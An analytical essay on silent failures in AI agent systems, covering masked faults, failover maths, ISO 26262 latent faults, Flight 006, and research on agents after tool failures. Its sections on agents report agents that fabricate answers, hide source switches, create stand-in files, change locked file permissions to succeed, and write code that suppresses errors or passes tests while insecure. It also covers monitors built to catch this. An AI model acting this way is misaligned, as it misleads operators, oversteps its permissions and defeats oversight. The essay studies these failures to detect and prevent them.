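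About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. Users had evidence of the fault that the operator's tests did not provide. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch differential observability.

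Anthropic writes that its benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks missed the degradation "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Suppose, for example, that a task has 20 steps, and a model makes a mistake on 1% of them but corrects nine in ten mistakes before they do any harm. It completes 98.0% of tasks. If a fault doubles the mistake rate, it completes 96.1%, and on a benchmark of 200 tasks a drop of two points could easily be chance. With the same fault, a model that never corrected itself would fall from 82% to 67%, which the benchmark would almost certainly reveal.

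Recovery was only one of the reasons the bugs were hard to detect, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how much it contributed. The evaluations were noisy, privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. A fault in 0.8% of requests is also hard to find with any benchmark. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system.

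An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler bug for eight months without anyone knowing. In December 2024, engineers found that on one type of chip the software occasionally dropped the most probable word fragment when the temperature was zero, and they added the workaround. In August 2025, they believed they had found the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, so they fixed it and removed the workaround. That exposed the compiler bug, a separate fault in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable fragments. People wrote that workaround, but an automatic repair that treats a symptom could hide a fault in the same way.

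### Failover uses up the reserve

Switching to a substitute hides a fault more completely than retrying does, because nothing fails after the switch. If the payment agent has two rate providers and one goes down, it can use the other every night and every payment will be correct. But the system no longer has a backup, so it will stop if the second provider also fails.

Engineers can calculate how much that matters. Let each of two replicas fail at a rate of $L$ per hour, and let repair proceed at a rate of $M$, so that the average repair takes $1/M$ hours. While both replicas work, the first failure comes after $1/(2L)$ hours on average. After that, either the second replica fails too or someone repairs the first. If $T_2$ and $T_1$ are the average times to total failure with two replicas working and with one,

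$$T_2 = \frac{1}{2L} + T_1, \qquad T_1 = \frac{1}{L+M} + \frac{M}{L+M}\,T_2$$

and solving the two equations gives

$$T_2 = \frac{3L + M}{2L^2}$$

With one failure per 1,000 hours and ten-hour repairs, $L$ is 0.001 and $M$ is 0.1, so total failure comes after 51,500 hours on average, or nearly six years. If nobody learns of the first failure, nobody repairs it, so $M$ is zero. The average then falls to 1,500 hours, about nine weeks, compared with 1,000 hours for a single provider with no substitute.

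| Average time to learn of the first failure and repair it | Average time to total failure |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 51,500 hours |
| 100 hours | 6,500 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Never | 1,500 hours |

The second provider therefore adds little benefit unless somebody restores the first. Users can't tell which row of the table applies to them, because their payments are correct until both providers are down.

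The formula assumes that the replicas fail independently. Suppose each still fails once per 1,000 hours, but one failure in 20 has a shared cause that brings down both. With ten-hour repairs, the average time to total failure drops from 51,500 hours to about 14,800. Even instant repair could not raise it above 20,000 hours, because the shared cause occurs that often on average. For example, two exchange-rate services might buy their data from the same source, or the agent might reach both through one account whose password expires.

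A comparison between two sources can also miss a fault when a shared cause makes both wrong in the same way. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary of the car-safety standard ISO 26262, gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors. If their readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state. If something makes both sensors wrong in the same way, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system does not detect the fault. Two rate services that both return 1.07 from the same bad source would also pass a comparison.

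### Latent faults in car safety

ISO 26262 treats the unnoticed loss of a safeguard as a separate hazard. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* restates the relevant terms. A single-point fault is one that no safety mechanism covers and that directly violates a safety goal. A multiple-point fault violates a safety goal only in combination with other, independent faults. It is latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver doesn't perceive it within a set interval. A latent fault doesn't make the car unsafe by itself, but it removes the protection against the next fault.

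ISO 26262 scores a hardware design separately on single-point faults and latent faults. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the latent-fault metric applies to faults that have a redundancy mechanism and the single-point metric to those that don't. The target values depend on the risk class, as Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU* notes. A design with a spare part must still meet the latent-fault target, which covers the possibility that the spare, or the part it backs up, fails without anyone noticing.

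The standard guards against failures like the one in *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020), which analyses an electronic power-steering unit with redundant sensors. The unit can always detect a sensor that stops, but a drifting sensor still appears to work, so the unit can find it only by comparing its readings with the others' and taking a vote. If two sensors drift, they outvote the good one and the driver loses control of the car. The first drifting sensor does no harm while the other two outvote it, but it needs to be replaced before a second one drifts.

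The safety mechanism can have a latent fault too. Microchip gives the example of faulty detection circuitry, which causes no trouble until there is something to detect. Similarly, in an agent system, a broken verifier that approves everything would look the same as a working one as long as the agent's answers are right, because both would approve them.

Agent developers can borrow the idea of a latent fault more easily than the hardware metrics for it, because those metrics deal with random failures, whose rates engineers can estimate. Many of a language model's mistakes are closer to what Microchip calls systematic failures, which follow from the design. Plain redundancy can't prevent these failures because both copies have the same defect. For example, two copies of one model may misread a smudged invoice in the same way.

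The definition of "latent" also needs adapting. An orchestrator that registers a timeout and switches to the second provider has detected the fault, so the fault isn't latent under the car standard's definition. But if the orchestrator records the fault only in a log that nobody reads, $M$ is still zero and the system still has about nine weeks.

### Flight 006

The same thing can happen when a system compensates for a fault gradually instead of switching to a spare. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost power. Thrust from the other three engines turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot countered this by turning the control wheel to the left, which moves surfaces on the wings. Using the rudder would have been more efficient, but the autopilot could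 not control it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reconstructed the next minutes from the flight recorder. These figures come from the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986):

| Time | Control wheel turned left | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° | About 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° | 3° left |
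| 10:13:43 | 22.9°, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 22.9° | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds, the correction more than tripled while the aircraft's bank hardly changed. Once the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll. At 10:14:50 the captain switched the autopilot off to bring the nose down faster. The aircraft turned over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries, and the plane lost large parts of its tail surfaces.

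Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, uses this accident to argue that automation is dangerous when it compensates without telling the crew. He compares a captain who hands the controls to an autopilot with one who hands them to the first officer. Both the autopilot and the first officer would correct for a weakening engine, but the first officer would probably remark at some point, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain would then start looking for a cause, even if neither pilot yet knew what was wrong.

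Another of his examples is a fuel leak that a captain reported to NASA in 1987. The autopilot had compensated for the growing fuel imbalance between the wings, which reached about 2,000 pounds. The crew found the leak because the flight engineer mentioned that the level in one tank was dropping when it shouldn't have been. The captain saw only then that the control wheel had turned to the right.

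The NTSB's findings only partly support Norman's account of Flight 006. He classes it as a case where the crew was unaware of the developing problem, and writes that they had too little time to respond once the autopilot reached its limit. According to the NTSB, the captain knew about the engine problem the whole time, and the crew had more than enough time to respond because they didn't lose control until more than three minutes after the engine lost thrust. Boeing instructed pilots in its training manual to use the rudder and switch off the autopilot after an engine failure. For most of the last minute, the captain's instruments showed the aircraft rolling to the right while he concentrated on the falling airspeed. The NTSB named his failure to monitor those instruments as part of the probable cause and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

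The two accounts agree that the captain didn't know how much the autopilot was compensating. The NTSB wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and that only the airspeed and the turning wheel would have shown the situation getting worse. The wheel was in plain view, but the captain didn't regularly check it and his hands weren't on it. Norman accepts that the information was available. He took part in an informal simulator re-enactment of the fuel leak, and the flight engineer missed the turned wheel again, although he had read the report of the original incident. An operator with a complete trace of an agent's retries can similarly miss them if nothing draws attention to them.

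Reporting a recovery doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the cause, either. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights in the four days before the accident. Both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and recorded the problem in the logbook. Mechanics inspected the engine after the first flight. After the second, they replaced several parts, and a test run was normal. Investigators later found that the engine received too little fuel when accelerating.

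Bainbridge (1983) had already argued that automation may add to human operators' problems instead of removing them. Norman agreed about the problems but rejected the usual conclusion that there is too much automation. In his view, designers leave out feedback because the equipment works without it. They consider an autopilot finished once it keeps the plane level, for example. He thought a programmer could easily make an autopilot report unusual corrections in a particular case, but that nobody knew how to build a machine that would notice such trends in general and report them without becoming a nuisance. A present-day language model could word such a report, but a simple count of repairs kept by the orchestrator would depend less on the model's judgement.

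### Is masking the purpose?

An engineer could reply that all this is fault tolerance working as intended. When one disk in Patterson's array can't read a sector, the array supplies the second copy, and the person opening the file never learns of the error. People buy such arrays for this reason, and treating every masked fault as a concealed problem would make every reliable system seem misleading.

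The reply is right about users, but it doesn't follow that operators should see the same thing as users. There are four possible combinations:

| | Operator knows of the fault | Operator doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| User gets the right result | The array supplies the second copy and reports the bad disk | The array supplies the second copy and reports nothing |
| User gets a wrong result or none | An ordinary outage | A gray failure, or a payment based on an invented rate |

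The two arrays in the top row give users the same service today, but the one that reports the bad disk will probably keep providing it for much longer, because someone will replace the disk. Telling operators about the repair still keeps the fault hidden from users, as they want, and helps the masking last.

A second objection is that operators have limited attention. If a system makes 10,000 tool calls a day and 2% fail, it has about 200 failed attempts a day, including retries. Nearly all are harmless, and if each one triggered an alert, operators would soon learn to ignore alerts. Norman makes the same complaint about cockpits in which every instrument has its own threshold and buzzer. But operators could get a daily count instead, which would show failed attempts rising from about 200 to almost 2,500 when the failure rate reaches 20%.

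The reply also holds only if the substitute is as good as the original. The array's second copy is identical to the first, so the user loses nothing by not knowing. But using yesterday's exchange rate makes the supplier's payment 182 euros too high, and the finance desk might reasonably want to know this even if the policy allows it. There is a case for telling users as well as operators when a recovery changes the quality of the result.

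The reply does not hold for silent errors, because a wrong payment is already a failure. The operator also cannot rely on the people affected to report it, since a supplier overpaid by 2,804 euros may not complain.

Some masked faults need no attention. If a provider is briefly congested and the second call succeeds, there is nothing left to repair. But an operator can tell only from a record of past retries whether the congestion was temporary or the provider is slowly failing.

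## When agents turn errors into plausible answers

Retries and substitutes hide a fault by producing a right answer despite it, but a language model can also hide one by producing a wrong answer that looks right. In ordinary software, a failed call usually raises an exception, which stops the program unless a programmer has written code to handle it. A language model continues the text in front of it, and a tool's reply is more text. The model can therefore keep writing fluently without the data it needs, whether the reply is "503 Service Unavailable", an empty list or last month's exchange rate. This is how the payment agent could come up with a rate of 1.07.

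Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". The system gives the operator false evidence that all is well, rather than just failing to warn them, as in a gray failure.

### From a malformed character to an invented crisis

An incident in the personal-assistant system Wu runs shows where the error signal can get lost. Every night, one job uses a model to extract points of interest from about 290 notes, then uses a model again to combine them into a digest.

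| What happened | State of the error signal |
|---|---|
| A malformed character in a note cut short a request to the model | An exception in the program |
| The software in front of the model rejected the request | An explicit error, HTTP 400 |
| A logging function wrote the error to the channel that normally carried results | Still explicit, but in the wrong place |
| The calling script saved that text as if it were the extracted points | Lost, because the software now treated the error as data |
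| The model looked for a theme in the saved text and described a "Hugging Face platform crisis" | Present only as the subject of a story |
| The system sent the digest on schedule | Invisible to the user |

Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis. The model made the story believable, but an ordinary script had already lost the error signal. The most important fix was therefore in the script, where Wu used one short operator to redirect the log messages to the separate channel for errors.

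An error can also lose detail as it passes from one program to the next. An evening digest failed two days running with the message "502: Bad Gateway" because daytime jobs had used up a provider's free quota. The provider's response included the cause, but three successive programs each passed on less information than they received. A person at least saw that the digest had failed. If the bare message had gone to a model instead, the model could only have guessed at the cause.

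In another incident, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told the user to change the computer's disk permissions. In a third, a model call failed, so a simple filter put leftover headings in the weekly review, and the status file wrongly recorded that a model had written it. Wu counts the third incident among four fabrication incidents in a collection of 22, so most of the silent failures had more ordinary causes, such as a job that nobody had scheduled.

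People caught most of the silent failures by reading the system's output, but this doesn't show that its 4,286 unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) worked poorly. Faults that the tests caught early never became silent failures, so they aren't in the collection. The figure of about 70% is also a rough share from one system with an unusually attentive operator, who classified the incidents with an AI assistant. The collection also excludes failures that nobody has noticed yet.

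Still, 67 of the checks were useless. For months, they had run an empty piece of code and reported success. Wu now tests each new check by deliberately causing the fault it should detect. A review of 15 incidents found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, but those added afterwards would have blocked 13 from recurring.

### What agents do with faulty data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents invent answers. They built a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server, and 30 tasks that each need two to seven tool calls. In each run, a program made one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on half of all retries. The other faults persisted, but every task had another route to the answer. Four agents completed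 2,100 runs with faults, and a separate model compared each final answer with the known one.

| Agent's model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |

An honest failure is a run in which the agent reports that it couldn't get the data, or gives no result. A fabrication is a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. In one example, an agent had to calculate total revenue, which was $48,750. The tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported $32,000 as "total revenue across all rows".

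More capable models tend to fabricate less, but not always. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. The highest fabrication rate comes from a small model released in 2024, so it is a poor guide to current agents.

The kind of fault made a large difference too:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
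| Malformed result | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial results is probably too low, because in 101 of those 324 runs the agent never made the chosen call or the fault left its result unchanged. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate among them was 56%.

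Kaynar and colleagues argue that fabrication usually starts when an agent first receives faulty data, accepts it as valid and builds on it, rather than after many failed retries. They call this "silent ingestion". In the 609 runs where the tool returned a partial or malformed result, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of cases, and 28% of those runs ended in fabrication.

They also report that agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried at most once. This comparison is weaker evidence because a partial result doesn't count as a visible failure, so nearly all the runs with partial results fall into the low-retry group whatever the agent did. Excluding runs with partial or malformed results would lower the 21% to roughly 14%.

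A controlled experiment supports their explanation better. Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

| Tool's reply | Fabrication |
|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% |
| A statement that the data is unavailable | 16.0% |

For DeepSeek, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with an explicit refusal. For the smallest Llama model, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error message helps only if the model uses it.

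### Telling the agent that something failed

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, agents responded to a tool failure by asserting a value they didn't have or inventing a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response envelope, the part of a reply that describes its status, signalled the failure. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly. None of the nine framework prompts audited included instructions for handling a tool failure.

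A tool's developer can therefore prevent some fabrication with little effort by making the tool report failures and missing data explicitly. For example, a rate service can reply "status: failed, no rate available" instead of "status: OK, rate: none", which leaves the model to infer that something went wrong. A database tool could likewise report that it returned 20 rows out of 40. But a tool can't report errors it doesn't detect, so a provider that returns 1.07 by mistake will mark the reply as a success.

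Telling the agent to be honest is less effective. When Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report missing data and never invent a value, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults. After denied permissions, it fell from 15% to 6%. But the instruction can't help an agent that doesn't recognise that anything is missing, and with partial results fabrication went from 38% to 40%.

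Having the agent reason in writing before it acts helps more. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while correct answers stayed at about 45.5%. About eight runs in a hundred therefore changed from an honest failure to a fabrication. With partial results, the fabrication rate reached 52%.

Not every fabrication is an oversight, though. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with broken tools or mismatched sources. Agents guessed results, ran unsupported simulations, switched sources without reporting it, and created local files to replace missing ones. Changing the prompt reduced this behaviour only a little. The study calls it deception, a word that doesn't suit an agent that adds up half the rows because it mistakes them for the whole table. Inattention is a less likely explanation for a made-up file, although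 the act alone doesn't show why the model did it.

Kaynar and colleagues' experiment normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek's share of correct answers after denied permissions rose from 10% to 82%. The benchmark counts these runs as successes, but an operator who had locked the file on purpose would probably disagree.

### Checking the answer against the tools' results

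Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a second and stronger model that works alongside ordinary code. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and may give the agent up to five corrections. Before the final answer goes out, it runs a series of checks:

1. For a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates the figure from the rows that the tools returned.
2. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tools' results and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
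3. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
4. For the remaining cases, a model checks whether the agent answered a different question from the one in the task.

A rejected answer goes back to the agent, which can revise it once. This design replaced an earlier one in which a model simply judged whether an answer was fabricated. The earlier version rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were right.

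The new monitor raised the rate of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. It made 6.4 extra model calls per run, compared with the agent's own 11 steps. The two Llama agents gained most, about 20 percentage points each, perhaps partly because a stronger model was advising them. Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. The monitor sometimes rejected correct answers because its recalculation was based on a misreading of the task.

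The monitor helped least with partial results, the most harmful fault, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor starts its step-by-step review after an error, and a partial result doesn't look like one, so it never acted in 224 of those 324 runs. The final checks don't help much either, because the $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received, and recalculating it gives the same total. To detect the missing rows, the monitor would need outside information, such as the number of rows in the table. Suresh Babu and Agrawal's verifier let no wrong answers through because it had this kind of information, in the form of each task's success criteria.

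### Coding agents that suppress errors

A coding agent can write software that keeps turning errors into plausible answers after the agent's run has ended. Suppose the agent has to stop the payment program from crashing when the rate service is down. It could make the program catch every exception and set the rate to 1.0. The crashes would stop, but on the next night that the service failed, the program would pay €110,000 for the $110,000 invoice, which is €10,000 too much. No model would be running at that point, so operators would have no reasoning to inspect, only a line of code that works as written.

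Jamie Twiss, who runs a company that builds risk models for lenders, described this pattern in an IEEE Spectrum article, *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026). Twiss writes that the main problems with generated code used to be bad syntax and faulty logic, which often showed up quickly, but that newer models such as GPT-5 more often write code that avoids crashing by removing safety checks or producing fake output in the right format. Twiss tried several ChatGPT versions on a program that referred to a nonexistent data column, a bug that no code change could fix. Older models tended to point out the missing column or add checks. This small test by one user doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

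Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any of its earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. This is the company's assessment of its own product, and a model that reports flaws more often may still write code that suppresses errors.

Tests often don't run such code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 code changes that five coding agents had submitted to software projects. Tests covered error-handling code least consistently, leaving up to 86% of it untested in Java and up to 81% in Python. A line that replaces a missing rate with 1.0 would be error-handling code.

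Tests may also contain artificial data in the form of mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, such as a fake rate service that always returns 1.10. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of coding agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of changes by others. Mocks are normal and useful, but a test that uses one can't detect that the real service has changed or stopped working. Neither study counted suppressed exceptions or invented data, so they show only that there are few obstacles to such code.

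Agents can also satisfy the tests without fixing the problem. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security tasks. In one task, a program passed text from outside straight into a system command, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

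Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 such silent failures in 1,030 valid runs. In 48% of them, the agent left out a necessary protection, in 31% the repair introduced a new weakness, and in 21% the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around. Some frameworks had a separate agent to review the code, but in the confirmed cases the reviewers let the weaknesses through, possibly in part because they used the same model as the agents that wrote the code.

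### Errors that survive discussion

Agents working in a group can still fail to correct errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer, on topics ranging from medicine and finance to programming. A model labelled the errors in each discussion, often with several labels. It found failures to recover from an error in 94.9% of the discussions and failures in how the group reached its decision in 83.4%.

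The 94.9% figure is nearly true by definition, since a group that makes an error and ends up wrong has failed to correct something. A comparison with 500 successful discussions is more informative. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error, but only 37% contained a recovery failure. A wrong understanding of the question persisted in 8% of the successful discussions and 60% of the failed ones. Nearly all the groups made errors, so the successful and failed ones differed mostly in whether they corrected them.

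Groups of agents often failed to correct wrong answers. Across the tests, when most agents started with a wrong answer, the group ended up right about a third of the time. Correct minorities gave up or lost the argument more than twice as often as they changed the group's answer. After a group had agreed too soon, its agents were also 2.8 times as likely as usual to ignore a later tool result, although this doesn't prove that the early agreement caused it.

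Better evidence reduced failures more than extra agents did. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Most of these tasks involved little tool use, so the results don't show how often a group would notice a partial result or a stale rate.

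### Why the published rates cannot be compared

The highest published share of silent failures comes from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, a set of tools for testing systems of several agents. They classed about 75% of failures as silent. This doesn't contradict the 5.5% to 25.9% that Kaynar and colleagues found, because the studies count different things:

| Study | What it counts | Out of |
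|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues: 6% to 26% | Wrong answers stated as fact | Runs with a deliberate tool fault |
| *Fabrication After Tool Failure*: 10% to 25% | Invented values or excuses | Cases in which a tool failed |
| Ma and colleagues: 75% | Incomplete or wrong answers with no error signal | Failed runs |
| Wu: about 70% | Failures that a person noticed in the output | Silent failures that came to light |
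| Bai and colleagues: 170 of 1,030 | Code that passes tests but is insecure | Valid runs on selected security tasks |
| Pitre and colleagues: 94.9% | Failures to correct an error | Discussions that ended wrong |

The last column matters as much as the definitions, because the fabrication rate depends on which runs are counted. Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 17.3% of runs with faults. Since 45.6% of those runs were correct, fabrications made up 32% of the runs that went wrong. If a tool fault occurred in only one run in 20, as might happen in a live system, fabrications would make up less than 1% of all runs.

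The figure from Ma and colleagues also includes much more than fabrication. Nearly half of the failures were missing or underspecified answers, and 28% were wrong facts. GPT-4o-mini classified the failures, and other models that repeated the work often disagreed on the type. In one case, an agent apologised and explained that its tools could not answer the question. One model classed this as an empty answer, and another classed it as a wrong fact, a label that would count a failure the agent had admitted as a silent one.

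Bai and colleagues can't provide a general rate either, because they chose tasks to find as many types of failure as possible, and later rounds focused on unclear or rare types. They also confirmed only cases that automatic security checks had flagged, so the 170 may leave out weaknesses that those checks missed.

An operator who wants a rate for a particular system has to measure it on that system. Kaynar and colleagues' design is a good one to follow because it requires known answers and separates honest failures from fabrications. Two other models graded the runs and agreed on 94% of them. When the same models classified how the agent had behaved, for example as looping or drifting from the task, they agreed on only 67%.

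### Is silent failure inevitable?

Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that silent failures are an unavoidable result of how language models work. The argument starts from 22 properties of agent systems, such as the ambiguity of language, randomness in the model's output and the loss of details when software shortens a long context. From these, Liu concludes that disorder grows exponentially unless fixed controls outside the model restrain it:

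$$S(t) = S_0\, e^{\alpha t}$$

Here $S$ is a disorder score, $S_0$ is its starting value, $t$ is the number of rounds of interaction, and $\alpha$ is a growth constant. Liu estimates $\alpha$ at 0.0046, a rate at which the score would double about every 150 rounds.

The formula can't hold for long because the score can't exceed 1. The score is a weighted average of shortfalls in the accuracy of messages, tasks and memory, each of which is at most 1. Under the formula, a system that starts at 0.1 would reach 1 after 500 rounds. One of Liu's graphs gives a constant of 0.040 for unprotected systems, almost nine times as large, and at that rate the score would reach 1 after 58 rounds.

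The experiments don't establish exponential growth either. They consist of more than 40,000 separate trials of passing messages between agents, recovering from errors, using shared files and carrying out single tasks. Such trials show little about what happens over hundreds of rounds. Some of the faults also have nothing to do with language. When two processes wrote to the same file without protection, 72% of trials ended with corrupted data. This can happen in any software, and programmers have long used locks to prevent it. In another test, with some processes reading and others writing, corruption fell from 34% with two processes to 7% with ten, even though Liu lists complexity as a cause of disorder.

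With safeguards that Liu designed, messages kept all their key points and corruption fell to zero. This doesn't contradict the claim, which applies only to systems without such controls, but it makes "inevitable" much weaker, since the word then means only that unprotected systems go wrong. Liu works for a company and proposes these safeguards as the remedy, so independent tests would be useful.

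Errors need not keep growing if something removes them. Suppose an agent's notes gain $a$ wrong entries per round, and a check removes a share $c$ of the existing ones. The number of wrong entries then settles at

$$E = \frac{a}{c}$$

If one new wrong entry appears every ten rounds and a check removes 5% of the wrong entries each round, their number settles at about two, however long the agent runs. If the check finds nothing, $c$ is zero and the errors accumulate linearly.

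A weaker version of the claim is sound: operators should expect some silent failures in any busy system, even if the error rate never rises. If each payment has a chance $q$ of being silently wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such error in $n$ payments is $1-(1-q)^n$. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 200 payments a night, that chance is 86% after ten nights.

Liu also recommends protecting irreversible actions with a control outside the model, such as a script that refuses to delete files without a verified backup. An instruction to check for a backup can drop out of the agent's context, but the script runs every time, so this is good advice even if disorder doesn't grow exponentially.

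## Repairs that change an agent's instructions, code or model

Lasting repairs, like the payment agent's edit to its own instructions, carry over into every later task. Most change only the harness (the instructions, memory, tools and connecting code around the model), because the companies that run agents often rent the model from someone else.

In all, a repair can change six things:

| What changes | What later tasks inherit | What the operator would normally see |
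|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A new rule in every task | Nothing, unless someone compares versions |
| Memory | A lesson, in any task similar enough to bring it up | Very little, because agents add memories all the time |
| Code and tools | New behaviour whenever the changed line runs | A list of changes, if the code is under version control |
| Tool permissions | A wider range of possible actions | An entry in an access log, but no error |
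| Routing between agents | A different agent's strengths and mistakes | A shift in workload |
| The model | Different judgement in every task | A model name in the logs, if anyone records it |

Changes to permissions need particular care because they rarely make anything fail. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists changed permission rules, along with new prompts and tests, among the possible outputs of an agent that improves other agents. An agent can also gain powers without a change to its permissions. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a customer-service agent writes itself a tool for sending bulk email. If the agent already had permission to send single emails, no access check would stop it.

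### How VIGIL turns a log into a repair

*VIGIL*, which Christopher Cruz published in December 2025, describes a lasting repair step by step. The program runs beside an agent and processes the agent's log in batches, usually covering the last 12 to 24 hours.

1. Fixed rules give each event a label and a strength from 0 to 1. The labels are names of emotions, though they work as severity categories. A reminder that fails after a delay of 180 seconds might count as "frustration" at 0.9.
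2. VIGIL stores the labels. Each one loses half its strength every 12 hours, and VIGIL discards most of those that start below 0.25.
3. It sorts the results into strengths, opportunities and failures. Frustration or anxiety of 0.4 or more counts as a failure.
4. It writes new instructions and proposes code changes to deal with the failures.

These settings suit severe, frequent faults. By the next night, a signal from the payment run has a quarter of its original strength. A fault that begins with slight delays may never enter the store.

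The agent's instructions have a protected section, which describes its identity and purpose, and an adaptive section, which VIGIL may rewrite. If an update changes even one byte of the protected section, VIGIL abandons the update. For code changes, VIGIL saves a list of lines to add and remove, with a note explaining why, for a developer to review. It never edits the agent's code directly.

An edit to the adaptive section can contradict the protected section without changing it. Suppose the payment agent's protected section requires the current exchange rate. VIGIL could add a line to the adaptive section allowing a stored rate whenever the lookup is slow, and the byte comparison would still pass because the protected section is unchanged.

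The 2025 paper offers very little evidence, since Cruz tested VIGIL on only one synthetic reminder agent, using a trace of 12 events. At first the agent announced success too early in all 12 cases, and after the changes it did so in none. The average delay before confirmation fell from 97 seconds to 8. Cruz doesn't explain why, and waiting for a confirmation shouldn't make it arrive sooner. The original log mixed local and universal time, so the 97 seconds may be partly a measurement error.

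During the test, VIGIL's own diagnostic tool crashed because one function called another incorrectly. VIGIL produced a good error report that identified the two functions and suggested two possible corrections, and a person then made the repair. Cruz nevertheless presents this as self-repair without outside intervention.

A 2026 version of *VIGIL* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, adds larger tests. In a comparison covering 20 agents and seven episodes, VIGIL was the only one of four systems to detect new kinds of failure, and none of the four raised false alarms. The results were identical across three random seeds, as one would expect from fixed rules, but this shows only that they are consistent, not that they are accurate.

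Cruz also ran VIGIL on 100 recorded cases from a coding agent. All 100 proposed changes were valid Python and ran successfully, but that doesn't show that they fixed the faults. Claude rated the changes 4.20 out of 5 for correctness. In the same study, GPT-4o inflated its scores for its own work by about a point, so model ratings are weak evidence here.

### Repairs that wait for approval

Airtop, whose customers build agents that operate websites, sells a more cautious form of self-healing. When a scheduled run fails, Airtop's software looks for the cause, changes a draft copy of the agent, tests it and notifies the owner. The live agent stays the same until the owner deploys the draft. Airtop doesn't attempt a repair if the owner needs to sign in somewhere or has run out of credit, since new code wouldn't fix either problem.

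Airtop also disables an agent after three failed runs in a row, unless the owner chooses another number. Any successful run resets the count. If runs fail independently with probability $f$, the average number of runs before three consecutive failures is

$$\frac{1-f^3}{f^3(1-f)}$$

An agent that fails half its runs reaches the limit after 14 runs on average, but one that fails a fifth of them takes 155, or about five months if it runs once a night. Both protections also depend on a run failing visibly, so a payment made at an invented rate would not trigger either of them.

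### Why passing the tests doesn't settle a repair

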